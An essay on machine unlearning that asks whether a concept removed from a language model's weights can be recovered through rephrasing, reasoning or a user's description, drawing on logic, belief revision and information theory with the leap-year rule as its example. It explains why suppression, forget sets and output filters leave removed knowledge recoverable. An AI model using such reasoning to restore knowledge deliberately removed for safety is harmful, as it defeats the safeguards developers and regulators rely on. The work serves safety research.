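# Can a concept be removed when it is recoverable from its description?

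## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Removing a concept from a language model means changing the model, or how it is trained, so that it lacks a particular piece of knowledge. A language model is a program that continues text. After developers train it on a very large collection of writing, it can answer questions about much of what that writing covered, including some that the developers or a regulator would rather it could not answer. Requests for removal come from people who invoke data-protection law, copyright holders, and people who worry that a model will help somebody build a weapon. Most of the research is called machine unlearning, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what would count as success.

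### How a model comes to have a concept

Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, that together determine how likely the model is to continue a text with any given word. During pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a passage, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes runs that cover billions or trillions of examples and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting weights contain no entry for a concept such as "leap years" that an engineer could look up and delete.

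Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, such as good answers to questions. This changes the same weights. Many removal methods are fine-tuning in reverse. The developer collects examples of the content to be removed, called a forget set, and adjusts the weights to make that text less probable. To limit the damage, the developer also uses a retain set, which contains examples of content the model should keep.

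The weights stay fixed while a user writes a prompt and the model continues it. The prompt may contain information that is not in the weights, and the model can use that information while it remains in the context, which researchers call in-context learning. So a concept in an answer can come from the weights or from the prompt, which the user controls. Companies also use filters to block certain questions or answers. A filter does not change the weights, and it does not protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filter.

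### Four claims about a missing rule

Most of what follows uses a harmless example, the leap year rule of the Gregorian calendar. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives the rule: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Suppose a developer changes a model's weights to remove this rule and announces that it is gone. The announcement could mean that the model does not state the rule, does not store it, cannot work it out from other information it stores, or cannot learn it from an explanation.

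Stopping a model from stating something is the easiest kind of removal to achieve and to test, but it is weak evidence of any deeper removal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "behavioral suppression" for blocking an output while the underlying influence may remain recoverable. The gap between what a model stores and what it states is large even in models that nobody has tried to alter. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three small open-weight models and sampled a thousand answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier, on separate questions, to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activity. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average, with a range of 14%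 to 57% across the models. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in a thousand attempts.

Larger models show something similar. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the original passage up to the point where the answer would come, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, produced 95–98% of the facts. When asked plain questions without being allowed to reason first, they failed on between a quarter and a third. Letting them reason before answering reduced this to 11–12%.

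Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if at least one suitable context brings it out, and as known only if the model answers correctly under every phrasing and in both directions (from subject to object and back). Both are sensible ways to measure knowledge, but removal has to mean that the fact is no longer encoded, because a model can stop knowing a fact in the stricter sense and still reveal it. If a developer makes the model fail on a single phrasing of the leap-year question, the model no longer "knows" the rule, yet a user who rephrases the question will still get it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises an even more demanding standard from philosophy, on which knowing a proposition requires believing everything that follows from it, so a model would lose the knowledge by losing just one consequence. A claim that the rule has been removed covers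 an unlimited number of contexts, and a single context that brings the rule out refutes it.

Even if the developer removes the stored rule, the model may still store the fact that the calendar has 97 leap days in every 400 years. One leap year in four would give 100, so three must be dropped, and any 400-year stretch contains exactly four century years. Anyone who also remembers that 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not can guess the rule. Calderon and colleagues classify some facts as ones a model has not stored but gets right by reasoning. These make up at most a fifth of the unstored facts, and some are probably lucky guesses or facts that their test for storage missed. But their questions needed only one step of reasoning, so they barely tested what a model can deduce.

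The claim about explanations is by far the strongest. A user can type the leap-year rule into the prompt, and a model that can divide by 4 and by 400 has everything it needs to apply it. To block this, the developer would have to produce a model that cannot follow a one-sentence definition even though it can otherwise handle every word in it. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for the leap-year rule without damaging much of the model's arithmetic.

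### Untraining and unlearning

The four claims describe a model by what it can do. Researchers more often define successful removal by comparison with a model that never saw the material to be removed, so the definition depends on what counts as that material. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different answers to that question.

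Untraining aims for the model that training on D minus S would have produced, where D is the training data and S is the forget set. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary between training runs, the standard definition compares probabilities. For any set of possible models, the probability that untraining produces a model in that set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with the two procedures swapped. When ε and δ are zero, the two procedures produce identical distributions of models. Unlearning, as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, aims instead for the model that training on D minus S-full would have produced, where S-full is every example of the concept in D and S is only a sample of S-full.

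They illustrate the difference with a data set of simple shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the circles right because many other circles remain to learn from, but it gets the star wrong because there are few other stars. After perfect unlearning, it gets all three wrong.

Suppose a developer collects fifty web pages that state the leap-year rule, called the forget set, and retrains a model from scratch without them. The new model will still learn the rule from other pages. Untraining aims only to match this retrained model, so it can succeed completely and leave the rule intact, and the best untraining algorithm may be one that does nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues make this point with an example's memorization score, which is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on it, minus the probability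 that it gets it right without training on it. When every score in the forget set is close to zero, the original model is already a good approximation of the retrained one. Unlearning, which aims to remove the rule itself, would require a large change to the model even with the same fifty pages.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested partial forget sets on image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In most tests they corrupted 1% of the training data, then retrained without the part of the corruption they supposed a developer had found. Removing 80% of the corrupted data was not enough to get rid of the effect. Another method failed completely when the corruption consisted of swapped labels between two classes, but it removed a planted trigger, a small patch of white pixels, after seeing only a tenth of the affected images. Removing the trigger reduced accuracy elsewhere. The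 method could therefore generalise from a sample to the whole, but the patch looks the same in every image, unlike a concept that thousands of people have put in their own words.

Some researchers think a model should keep information that also appears in the data it is allowed to retain. The same information often appears in both the forget set and the retain set in different wording, and the benchmark *DUSK* (2025) tests whether a method removes only what the forget set alone supports. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data, so a correctly unlearned model should still answer if permitted text also contains the information. Triantafillou and colleagues make much the same distinction, but they call this deletion "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removal that goes beyond the specified data. Deleting specified text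 may be exactly right for a person who wants their records out of the training data, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants a model to lack a weapon recipe if the retained text also contains it.

The regulator needs S-full, but Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to specify in practice. Outsiders usually cannot see what a large model was trained on, and the forget set they use may not even be in the training data. Perfect access to the data would not fully solve the problem, because a sample does not determine what it is a sample of. Fifty pages about leap years could stand for the leap-year rule, the Gregorian calendar, or divisibility. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, arise from so many different examples that no natural S-full exists, and Triantafillou and colleagues leave these outside their definition.

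*Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that broadening a forget request to include material the model had never seen did little for forgetting and caused most of the damage to what the model should have kept. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) replaces the list of examples with two probability distributions, one unwanted and one wanted. The data must lie at least a set distance from the unwanted distribution and within a set distance of the wanted one. However, someone still has to specify the unwanted distribution.

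### Everything that says it, and everything that leads to it

Which texts belong in S-full depends on what counts as the concept. Defined narrowly, the concept is the paraphrase-closure of a target statement T, meaning all statements that say the same thing as T in any wording or language. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses the notation s ≡ s′ for two sentences that express the same proposition, so the paraphrase-closure of T is every s for which s ≡ T.

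Nobody can list every version of the leap year rule. It can be stated in any language and also in code, and *A leap year check in three instructions* (Hüffner, 2025) gives several code versions. One replaces 100 and 400 with 25 and 16, which is safe because the program has already checked divisibility by 4. Another equivalent test, which looks nothing like the rule, counts a year as a leap year when its greatest common divisor with 80 is larger than its greatest common divisor with 50. (These divisors are 20 and 50 for 1900, and 80 and 50 for 2000.) Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge over every wording of a question, but their experiment used only one wording for each question because more would have taken too much computation.

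Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a wider set, the forget-closure, as something to remove before testing whether a model can rediscover a result. It takes in the paraphrases together with whatever would let someone work the target out. Yang lists five components, and the leap-year rule has an instance of each:

- Direct statements of the target, including proofs and code. Here, the rule as the Naval Observatory gives it.
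- Paraphrases, such as the same rule in Spanish.
- Building blocks that entail the target. If only century years break the four-year rhythm, the pattern repeats every 400 years, and 2000 was a leap year while 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not, the rule follows.
- Chains of several steps that reconstruct it indirectly. 28 February 1900 was a Wednesday and 1 March a Thursday, so there was no day between them, and old newspapers would settle the other centuries in the same way.
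- Different formulations that yield the same answers. Hüffner has an expression with three unexplained constants that gives the right verdict for every year from 0 to 102499 and then goes wrong.

That last expression also shows why a list made in advance would not stay complete. Hüffner did not know the constants beforehand; a solver found them in about half an hour.

Yang's paper is a proposal without experiments, and the forget-closure is harder to define than the five headings suggest. One difficulty is that a consequence of the forgotten fact can also be used to recover it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. It probably should, since anyone who knows where the tower stands can then infer that the capital is Paris. But deleting the tower's location would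 block that inference equally well. Someone has to choose what to delete, because logic does not favour either option and, as Yoon and colleagues observe, the training data do not settle such questions of scope either.

The forget-closure also grows with the ability of whoever does the reasoning. A reader who does not think to compare two weekdays from 1900 cannot infer the leap-year rule from them, but a model that can combine scattered dates over many steps can. A developer who had compiled the closure for last year's model would therefore have to extend it for this year's. For a convention, the growth eventually stops, because the astronomy alone does not determine the rule that Pope Gregory XIII chose in 1582. The seasons repeat about every 365.2422 days, and his 97 leap days in 400 years approximate that well, but 31 in 128 would be closer. The closure of a theorem has no such limit,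 because the axioms entail the theorem, so Yang has to choose a set of permitted axioms and tools to exempt.

What could a developer achieve by removing a concept from a model if the concept stays the same however it is worded, and anyone who can describe it can restore it?

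## Why deleting a defined term leaves its content in place

Logicians have studied a simpler version of this question since the nineteenth century. They ask what remains of a theory (a set of sentences in a formal language) when you remove a word or a belief from it. Their answers are exact, but they describe perfect reasoners, and language models reason imperfectly.

### Two requirements on a definition

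Take a language that has words for numbers and for divisibility but no word for leap years. Someone adds the word with this definition: *y* is a leap year if and only if 400 divides *y*, or 4 divides *y* and 100 does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls the language without the new word the ground language, and sets out two requirements that such a definition traditionally has to meet. (Folklore credits them to the Polish logician Leśniewski, wrongly according to the entry.)

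Eliminability requires that every sentence containing the new word have an equivalent in the ground language. "2000 is a leap year" becomes "400 divides 2000, or 4 divides 2000 and 100 does not", which is true because 2000 is five times 400. General claims can be translated in the same way. "Every leap year is even" becomes "every number that 400 divides, or that 4 divides and 100 does not, is even", which is clumsier but just as easy to prove.

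Conservativeness requires that the definition not let anyone prove anything new in the old vocabulary. If a theorem does not contain the words "leap year", a mathematician who can prove it with the definition can also prove it without. Deleting the term and its definition therefore leaves every theorem about numbers that does not use the term provable. By eliminability, the theorems that did use the term can still be stated and proved with its definition written out in full.

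Deleting a defined term may still remove a concept from the language. Eliminability applies to whole sentences, so the traditional account allows that a definition adds a new concept even though it adds no new proposition. Without the term "leap year", a speaker has to spell out three divisibility tests in every sentence about leap years. That is inconvenient, but it would hardly satisfy a regulator who wanted the content removed.

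Whether a definition meets the two requirements depends on the ground language. If the language also has terms for days, "leap year" could mean "year with a 29 February". The Gregorian rule would then no longer be a definition, because it would let us prove that 2100 will have no 29 February, which arithmetic alone does not settle. The rule would carry information about the calendar, and someone who lacked that information could not recover it by rewriting sentences. Most of what developers want to remove is information in this sense. For example, a regulator worried about a weapon recipe is concerned with the procedure, and would gain little from a model that had lost only the weapon's name.

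Some words can't be replaced by any description. A person who points at a branch and says "let's call that insect Charlie" may be naming something that the language previously had no way to pick out. According to the encyclopedia, such pointing definitions can fail both requirements. Someone who deletes the name "Charlie" may lose the ability to talk about that insect, and a description in the remaining vocabulary won't restore it.

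### Definitions that nobody wrote down

A developer might delete the explicit definition and leave only scattered sentences that use the term. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem that limits what this can achieve. The theorem applies to first-order theories, which can generalise over objects ("every year") but not over properties of objects ("every property of years").

Let T be a theory that uses a term P alongside other vocabulary. T defines P implicitly if, once we fix the objects and the meanings of the other words, only one meaning for P makes T true. T defines P explicitly if it implies a sentence of the form "for every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)", where the formula φ uses only the other words. An explicit definition leaves P only one meaning. Beth proved the converse, which van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, describes as "not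 at all trivial". If T fixes the meaning of P, then a definition of P in the other words exists, even if nobody has written it down.

One proof uses Craig's interpolation theorem. When one first-order sentence implies another, a third sentence follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. The proof takes two copies of T, one with P and one with a fresh term P′. If T leaves only one possible meaning for P, then "T(P) and P(c)" implies "if T(P′), then P′(c)". The vocabulary these two sentences share includes neither P nor P′, so the third sentence describes c without using either, and that description is the definition of P.

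Alessandro Padoa observed in 1900 that a theory does not define a term if two interpretations make the theory true and differ only on that term. Suppose a theory contains only two claims about leap years, that every leap year is divisible by 4 and that 2000 was one. Both the Gregorian calendar and the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, fit this theory. Arithmetic is the same under both, but 1900 is a leap year only in the Julian calendar. The Gregorian rule therefore cannot be deduced from the theory. A developer who wants to remove a concept should likewise want what remains to be compatible with more than one answer.

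Beth's theorem fails for second-order theories, which generalise over properties, and it doesn't guarantee that the definition is short or that anyone will find it. But it does show that dependence brings reduction in any first-order theory that fully fixes one term by means of others. This limits part of the appeal of supervenience, which, as van Benthem explains, is that dependence need not bring reduction. Philosophers often say that one kind of fact supervenes on another, for example the mental on the physical, when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second.

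### Forgetting a word

Logicians have an operation that they call forgetting, and its oldest version goes back to George Boole in 1854. To forget a statement p from a theory T, write T with "true" in place of p, write it again with "false" in place of p, and join the results with "or":

forget(T, p) = T[p/true] or T[p/false]

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter extended forgetting to first-order logic in 1994. Delgrande's *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (2017) generalised it to any logic with a well-defined notion of consequence.

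Suppose Dana was born in some year from 1900 to 2000. Let p be "the year was a leap year", q be "the year is divisible by 4" and r be "the year was not 1900". For those years, the calendar rule reduces to "p if and only if (q and r)".

Forgetting p from that sentence means taking the version where p is true and the version where p is false, and joining them with "or". The first version is "q and r", and the second is "not (q and r)". The joined sentence is true whatever Dana's age, so it is uninformative. Forgetting p removes only the link between "leap year" and its condition. It loses no information about q and r, because the original sentence gave no information about Dana's birth year in those terms.

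We can also add p, the claim that Dana's birth year was a leap year, to the same sentence. Setting p to true again gives "q and r", and setting it to false gives a contradiction, which adds nothing to an "or". The result is "q and r", which means that 4 divides the year and the year was not 1900. The theory no longer has a term for leap years, but it keeps all its information about Dana. Anyone who adds the definition back can derive p.

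Forgetting a term also keeps conclusions that were reached through it. For example, forgetting q in "if p then q" and "if q then r" leaves "if p then r". This is intended, since Delgrande defines the result of forgetting some vocabulary as everything that follows from the theory and does not mention that vocabulary. One use is to speed up a database by discarding words that are irrelevant to a query. The aim there is to preserve the remaining content, whereas a regulator wants nearly the opposite.

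Forgetting a word can lose content when the theory does not define it. For example, forgetting "student" in "John or Sue is a student, and Joan is a teacher" leaves "John or Sue has some property, and Joan is a teacher". Everybody has some property, so the information about John and Sue is lost. How much is lost in general depends on how much of the term the remaining words can express.

Deleting a word is a poor way to remove one claim. In Delgrande's example, a knowledge base for British Columbia contains the claim that hummingbirds arrive when the salmonberry flowers, which a changing climate has made false. Forgetting "hummingbird" would remove that claim, but also everything about the birds' size and colouring. A developer who deletes a word can therefore lose harmless facts that depend on it while still keeping harmful facts that can be stated without it.

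Lin and Reiter also described forgetting a single fact, such as that John is a student. Delgrande objects that this is a different operation, because no word leaves the language. Deleting the sentence "John is a student" is not enough to remove the fact, because the theory also implies "there is someone who is John and who is a student", from which the deleted sentence follows. Removing the proposition requires an operation logicians call contraction.

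### Giving up a belief

The standard theory of contraction is the AGM model, published in 1985 and named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) still treats it as the core of the field. The model represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it. Contracting K by p means replacing K with a smaller set that does not imply p.

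A person who believes a, and believes "if a then b", is committed to b. To give up b, they must give up a or the conditional, and logic does not determine which. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, give this example. You believe that John comes from Portugal, that Pedro comes from Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, so you infer that Massaguassú is in Portugal. When you learn that it is in Brazil, you have to give up at least one of the three beliefs.

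To remove a belief b from a set of beliefs K, an operation called contraction, the AGM model uses a ranking to choose which beliefs to give up. One collects the largest subsets of K that do not imply b, selects the best, and keeps what the selected subsets have in common. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, so laws of nature would generally be kept over single facts. A regulator would need a different ranking that weighs a belief's danger against its usefulness. Almeida and Casals complain that the theory needs such preferences but offers little guidance on where to get them, and add that exact contraction is intractable in the worst case.

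Sven Ove Hansson's version of contraction is the most useful one for thinking about removal. It works on a belief base, a plain list of beliefs that need not contain all their consequences. A kernel for p is a minimal set of beliefs on the list that implies p, so that if any member goes, the rest no longer imply it. To give up p, one removes at least one member of every kernel. Here is a small base for the calendar:

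- Apart from century years, the leap years are exactly those that 4 divides.
- Any 400 years in a row contain 97 leap years.
- 2000 was a leap year.
- 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not.

The Gregorian rule is not on the list, but it follows from the first two beliefs together with either of the others, because the figure of 97 leaves room for only one leap year among four century years. The base therefore has two kernels for the rule. Removing the belief about 2000 does not remove the rule, which still follows from the first two beliefs and the one about 1700, 1800 and 1900. Both kernels contain the figure of 97, so removing that figure breaks them both.

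This requires far fewer deletions than Yang's forget-closure, since one well-chosen cut may be enough. But the person making the cut has to know every kernel, because any overlooked derivation leaves the target in place. If the base also lists the rule itself, that entry is a kernel on its own.

Two belief bases can imply all the same beliefs and still respond differently to the same change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs separately, but Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. If language models differ in a similar way, a developer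 could not predict from a model's answers before a concept is removed which other answers the removal would change.

### What comes back with the belief

The recovery postulate of the AGM model bears directly on whether describing a concept restores it. The postulate requires that if a person gives up p and later accepts p again, all the original beliefs return. In symbols, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, where K is the original set of beliefs, ÷ is contraction, and + adds a belief along with its consequences.

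Suppose someone believes a and "if a then b", and their set of beliefs is closed under logical consequence. The set then also contains "if b then a", which follows trivially from a. If they give up b by dropping a, nothing forces them to drop "if b then a" as well, so a contraction that loses as little as possible keeps it. If somebody later persuades them of b, they can infer a again from that conditional. This would be an awkward result for concept removal, because a developer could delete a premise to protect the target, and a user who merely stated the target would get the premise back as well.

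Philosophers have argued about recovery more than about any other postulate in the theory. One example in its favour is a person who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket, then believes it again, and seems to return to exactly the beliefs she started with. One counterexample is a reader who learned from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When he discovers that the book is a novel, he stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells him that she did have a child. Recovery requires him to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although his only evidence for either was the novel. In another counterexample, somebody believes that George is a mass murderer, then stops believing that he is a criminal at all. If that person now learns that George is a shoplifter, and hence a criminal, recovery requires them to believe again that he is a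 mass murderer.

I find the counterexamples convincing as a guide to how people should reason, but logicians have had trouble giving up the postulate. One proposed replacement allows a belief to go only if it contributes in some way to the implication of p. For logically closed sets, this seemingly weaker condition implies recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an operation called severe withdrawal, which avoids recovery. But under it, a scholar who could give up her belief about where her car is and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* could not give up the Shakespeare belief and keep the one about her car. The encyclopedia entry's July 2026 revision still lists finding a plausible alternative for closed sets as an open problem.

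Belief bases avoid the difficulty because they don't keep conditionals that merely followed from other beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, a base contains the belief that someone tossed a coin and the belief that it landed heads, which implies that someone tossed it. Giving up the belief in the toss therefore means giving up the belief in heads, and accepting the toss again doesn't bring heads back. What returns with a restored belief thus depends on what the removal left in place, and a policy of losing as little as possible tends to leave more. Developers who use a retain set follow a similar policy, though this alone doesn't show that a network keeps such conditionals.

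### Where the analogy with a network breaks down

The encyclopedia calls logical closure "clearly an unrealistic idealization" even for people. Levi defended it by arguing that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, which is usually far more than they actually believe. The gap is at least as wide for a neural network, which stores weights rather than the sentences of a theory. Even if b follows from what a model stores, the model may never produce b.

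Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, examined how far the theory of belief revision applies to methods that change individual facts in a language model. They doubt that there is always a single set of beliefs to revise, since a model may express the beliefs of different people in different contexts. They also see no reason to expect anything like rational revision from a little fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. They trained a language model from scratch on text they generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gave the exact probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each related fact after an edit. After an edit, the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. The edits generalised poorly to related facts and left the language model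 with inconsistent beliefs.

The models and data were artificial, but the result suggests that removing a premise from a network may not remove the conclusions that follow from it. In a belief base, a belief held only because it was derived from others disappears when they are removed. But a network's training text may have contained the conclusion thousands of times, independently of the premises, so the network can still produce it after the premises are gone.

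The same lack of closure can also help the developer. A target may follow from the remaining facts only by a derivation that the model never carries out, and removing the direct statement would then be enough in practice. Experiments are needed to show how often models carry out such derivations. Models can also recover more than is derivable, since they can guess a rule that their remaining facts do not prove.

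The user can also do some of the reasoning. If the model answers one question with a and another with "if a then b", the user can infer b.

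## What a description can carry and what recovery costs

A user who gets a and "if a then b" from a model needs only one step of reasoning to reach b. Other removed concepts would take far more help to restore. The recovery cost of a concept is the information, examples or computation that someone must supply before a model that lacks the concept can use it. Information is the easiest of these to define exactly.

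### Counting what is missing

Suppose a developer removes the leap year rule from a model and then asks the model for it many times. Let p be the probability that an answer gives the right rule, in any wording. The missing information is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if half the answers are right and 10 bits if one in 1,024 is. A hint that raises p from one in 1,024 to one in two therefore supplies 9 bits.

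This number describes the model's answers, which can leave out much of what its weights contain, as Gekhman and colleagues found. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity gets around this by allowing every possible way of reading the weights. K(x | y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as an input. Let x be the removed content and y the weights together with the user's prompt. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, proves results which imply that, for any computable guessing procedure P,

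−log₂ P(x | y) ≥ K(x | y) − K(P) − c

where K(P) is the length of the shortest description of the procedure and c is a constant. A simple procedure therefore can't guess a long and complicated text from weights and a prompt that contain little information about it. The inequality doesn't work in the other direction. If sampling keeps producing the content, the information is there, but if sampling fails, some other procedure might still extract it.

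Nobody can compute K in general. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, also warn that the choice of programming language can change its value by an additive constant, so an exact figure for one short string means little. For a target of a few dozen bits, the probability p is more useful.

### A telephone number and a calendar

There are ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, so a model that doesn't know one picked at random is missing log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. Knowing arithmetic or a million other people's numbers doesn't help. (Actual telephone numbers are less random. Someone who knows the three-digit area code is missing only about 23 bits.) Cleverer encoding can't make most random numbers much shorter either. Grünwald and Vitányi show that fewer than one string in a thousand of any given length can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

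Nothing left in the model identifies the right guess either. A user could check guesses by dialling them, but trying them all at one call a minute would take about 19,000 years.

"Dana's telephone number" describes exactly one number but gives none of its digits. A reader can recover missing information from a description only if the description contains that information or the reader can look it up. A model without access to a directory could recover Dana's number only from a description that in effect gives the digits.

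Missing information can sometimes be recovered by computation if there is a way to check guesses. Suppose the model has lost the number but kept its hash, a value that is easy to compute from the number but hard to reverse. An ordinary computer could try all ten billion numbers in minutes and keep the one that matches. Under Kolmogorov complexity, the number counts as almost fully present, because a short program can run this search and the measure ignores running time. The computation needed for recovery therefore has to be measured separately. Researchers who filter training data report it as a slowdown, the factor by which filtering multiplies the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

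The leap year rule is much easier to recover. Suppose a model has lost it but still stores the length of the solar year, 365.2422 days, and the fact that calendars keep pace with the seasons by adding whole days. It can then propose rules and check them:

| Which years are leap years | Average year in days | Time to drift by one day |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth year | 365.2500 | about 130 years |
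| Every fourth year, except century years | 365.2400 | about 450 years |
| As above, but keeping centuries divisible by 400 | 365.2425 | about 3,300 years |
| As above, but keeping centuries divisible by 500 | 365.2420 | about 5,000 years |

The third row is the Gregorian rule, with an average of 365 + 1/4 − 1/100 + 1/400 days, and the U.S. Naval Observatory gives the same figure of 3,300 years for it to drift by one day. The length of the solar year rules out the first two rules but fits 500 slightly better than 400. A model that assigns equal probability to 400 and 500 is missing 1 bit. Telling it that 2000 was a leap year doesn't help, since both numbers divide 2000. Telling it that 1600 was a leap year identifies the rule, since only 400 divides 1600.

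The single bit assumes that the model's candidates are already limited to rules of this form, but other rules exist. According to the Java Glossary's *leap year*, the astronomer John Herschel proposed dropping one more leap year every 4,000 years, and the Greek Orthodox church replaces the 400-year exception with a different one. If the model assigned equal probability to a thousand rules, it would be missing about 10 bits, but a few remembered leap years would quickly reduce that number.

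Knowledge is derivable to the extent that the model's other knowledge reduces the missing information, and the rest is arbitrary. A telephone number is entirely arbitrary, while the leap year rule is mostly derivable except for the choice of 400.

Better reasoning can recover only the derivable part, so it won't bring back a telephone number that has really been removed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this limit to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. It divides a model's parameters (its weights) into those for facts, those for procedures such as reasoning, and those for language. Better training can make procedures and language more compact, but specific facts still take up at least as much room as their information content. A single fact needs little room. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), models of up to 20 million parameters,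 trained on random sequences, memorised about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a telephone number takes up the capacity of nine or ten parameters.

So removal could work well for a person's address or a password, but it looks less promising for dangerous procedures. Chemistry limits which procedures can work, and one group's choice among the workable ones may be arbitrary, but a user who wants a result doesn't need to recover that particular choice. Similarly, someone who only wants a calendar that keeps up with the seasons can use the 500-year rule without learning what Pope Gregory decided.

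### Would the idea grow back?

In *Truly Part Of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) suggests testing your understanding of an idea by asking whether you could regenerate it if somebody deleted it from your mind. A program that only stores "seven plus six is thirteen" can't recover that fact after losing it, whereas a program that can add will work it out again. Yudkowsky was writing about people, for whom being able to regenerate an idea is a good sign, but a developer who has removed a concept from a model wants the model to be unable to regenerate it.

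Yudkowsky adds, "The deeper the deletion, the stricter the test." He thinks he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he lost every proof of it. If he lost the theorem as well, he is less sure he would notice there was anything to prove. But he thinks he could calculate the third side of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 if someone told him it was calculable. He is less confident that he could reinvent the notion of proof itself.

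In the triangle example, being told that an answer exists is part of the help. A user who asks a model for a removed concept gives it the same help, so we should measure the information the model still lacks after it receives the question. A model that would never generate anything about the topic unprompted may need only a few more bits of information to produce the answer once a user asks.

One reader of the essay, Bob, had rederived the quadratic formula for his daughter and could not tell how far faint memories had guided him. A developer who watches a model work out a supposedly deleted rule likewise cannot tell whether the model is deriving the rule or following traces that the removal missed. Regeneration also depends on overlap between what is deleted and what is kept. Another reader, Nominull, who memorises as little as possible and derives the rest, remarked that random deletions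 from such a compressed store would soon become unrecoverable.

Some things can't be worked out from other knowledge because they don't overlap with it. In the later discussion *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, the commenter Logos01 points out that you can work out that the heavier of two objects moving at the same speed has more kinetic energy, but you can't work out Logos01's given name. Vocabulary falls in between. Doug_S., a commenter on the original essay, says that nobody can derive a foreign word for "desk" from anything but the word itself, while another commenter replies that knowing several languages makes some words guessable.

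### Can everything be put into words?

A user can restore a concept by describing it only if a description can convey it. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that "all cognitive experience and its classification is conveyable in any existing language." He was answering Bertrand Russell, who thought that nobody could understand the word "cheese" without a nonlinguistic acquaintance with cheese. Jakobson replied that a person from a culture without cheese can understand it as "food made of pressed curds" if they know what curds are. He added that we understand the words "nectar" and "ambrosia" though nobody has tasted either. When a language lacks a word for something, its speakers can describe it, as Chukchee speakers did when they called a screw a "rotating nail".

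A definition is short only for a reader who already knows the other words in it, such as "curds" in a definition of cheese. A developer could in principle make cheese harder to describe by removing the concept of curds too, but would then have to remove whatever concepts describe curds.

Jakobson makes an exception for poetry, where the sound and grammar of the words are part of the content. Translation can also slightly change what an ordinary sentence conveys. "I hired a worker" doesn't specify the worker's sex or whether the hiring was completed, but a Russian translator has to choose forms that do. Jakobson holds that all languages can convey the same things but differ in what they require speakers to specify.

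The philosopher Jerrold Katz generalized this into the principle, often called effability, that any language can express any proposition. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* defends it and maintains that every attempted counterexample has failed. *Philosophy and Translatability*, a dissertation on the subject, finds that linguists' counterexamples have severe consequences for Katz's exact formulation, although a slightly weaker principle may survive. A weaker principle is enough here, because someone restoring a procedure needs a translation that works, even if it loses some nuance.

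W. V. Quine questioned whether there is a fact of the matter about what a foreign sentence means. *Indeterminacy and Translatability* explains his argument through a linguist who meets an unknown language. The linguist can match some sentences to what speakers observe when they say them, but must choose arbitrarily among incompatible translations of the rest. If Quine is right, the paraphrase-closure of a statement has no definite boundary, because "says the same thing" has no definite meaning for sentences that can't be matched to observations. That would be a problem for anyone trying to certify that a model had lost a proposition in every language. But it would do little to reassure the regulator, because Quine's rival translations all fit what speakers observably do, and if a foreign text enables its readers to carry out a procedure, it hardly matters which translation is correct.

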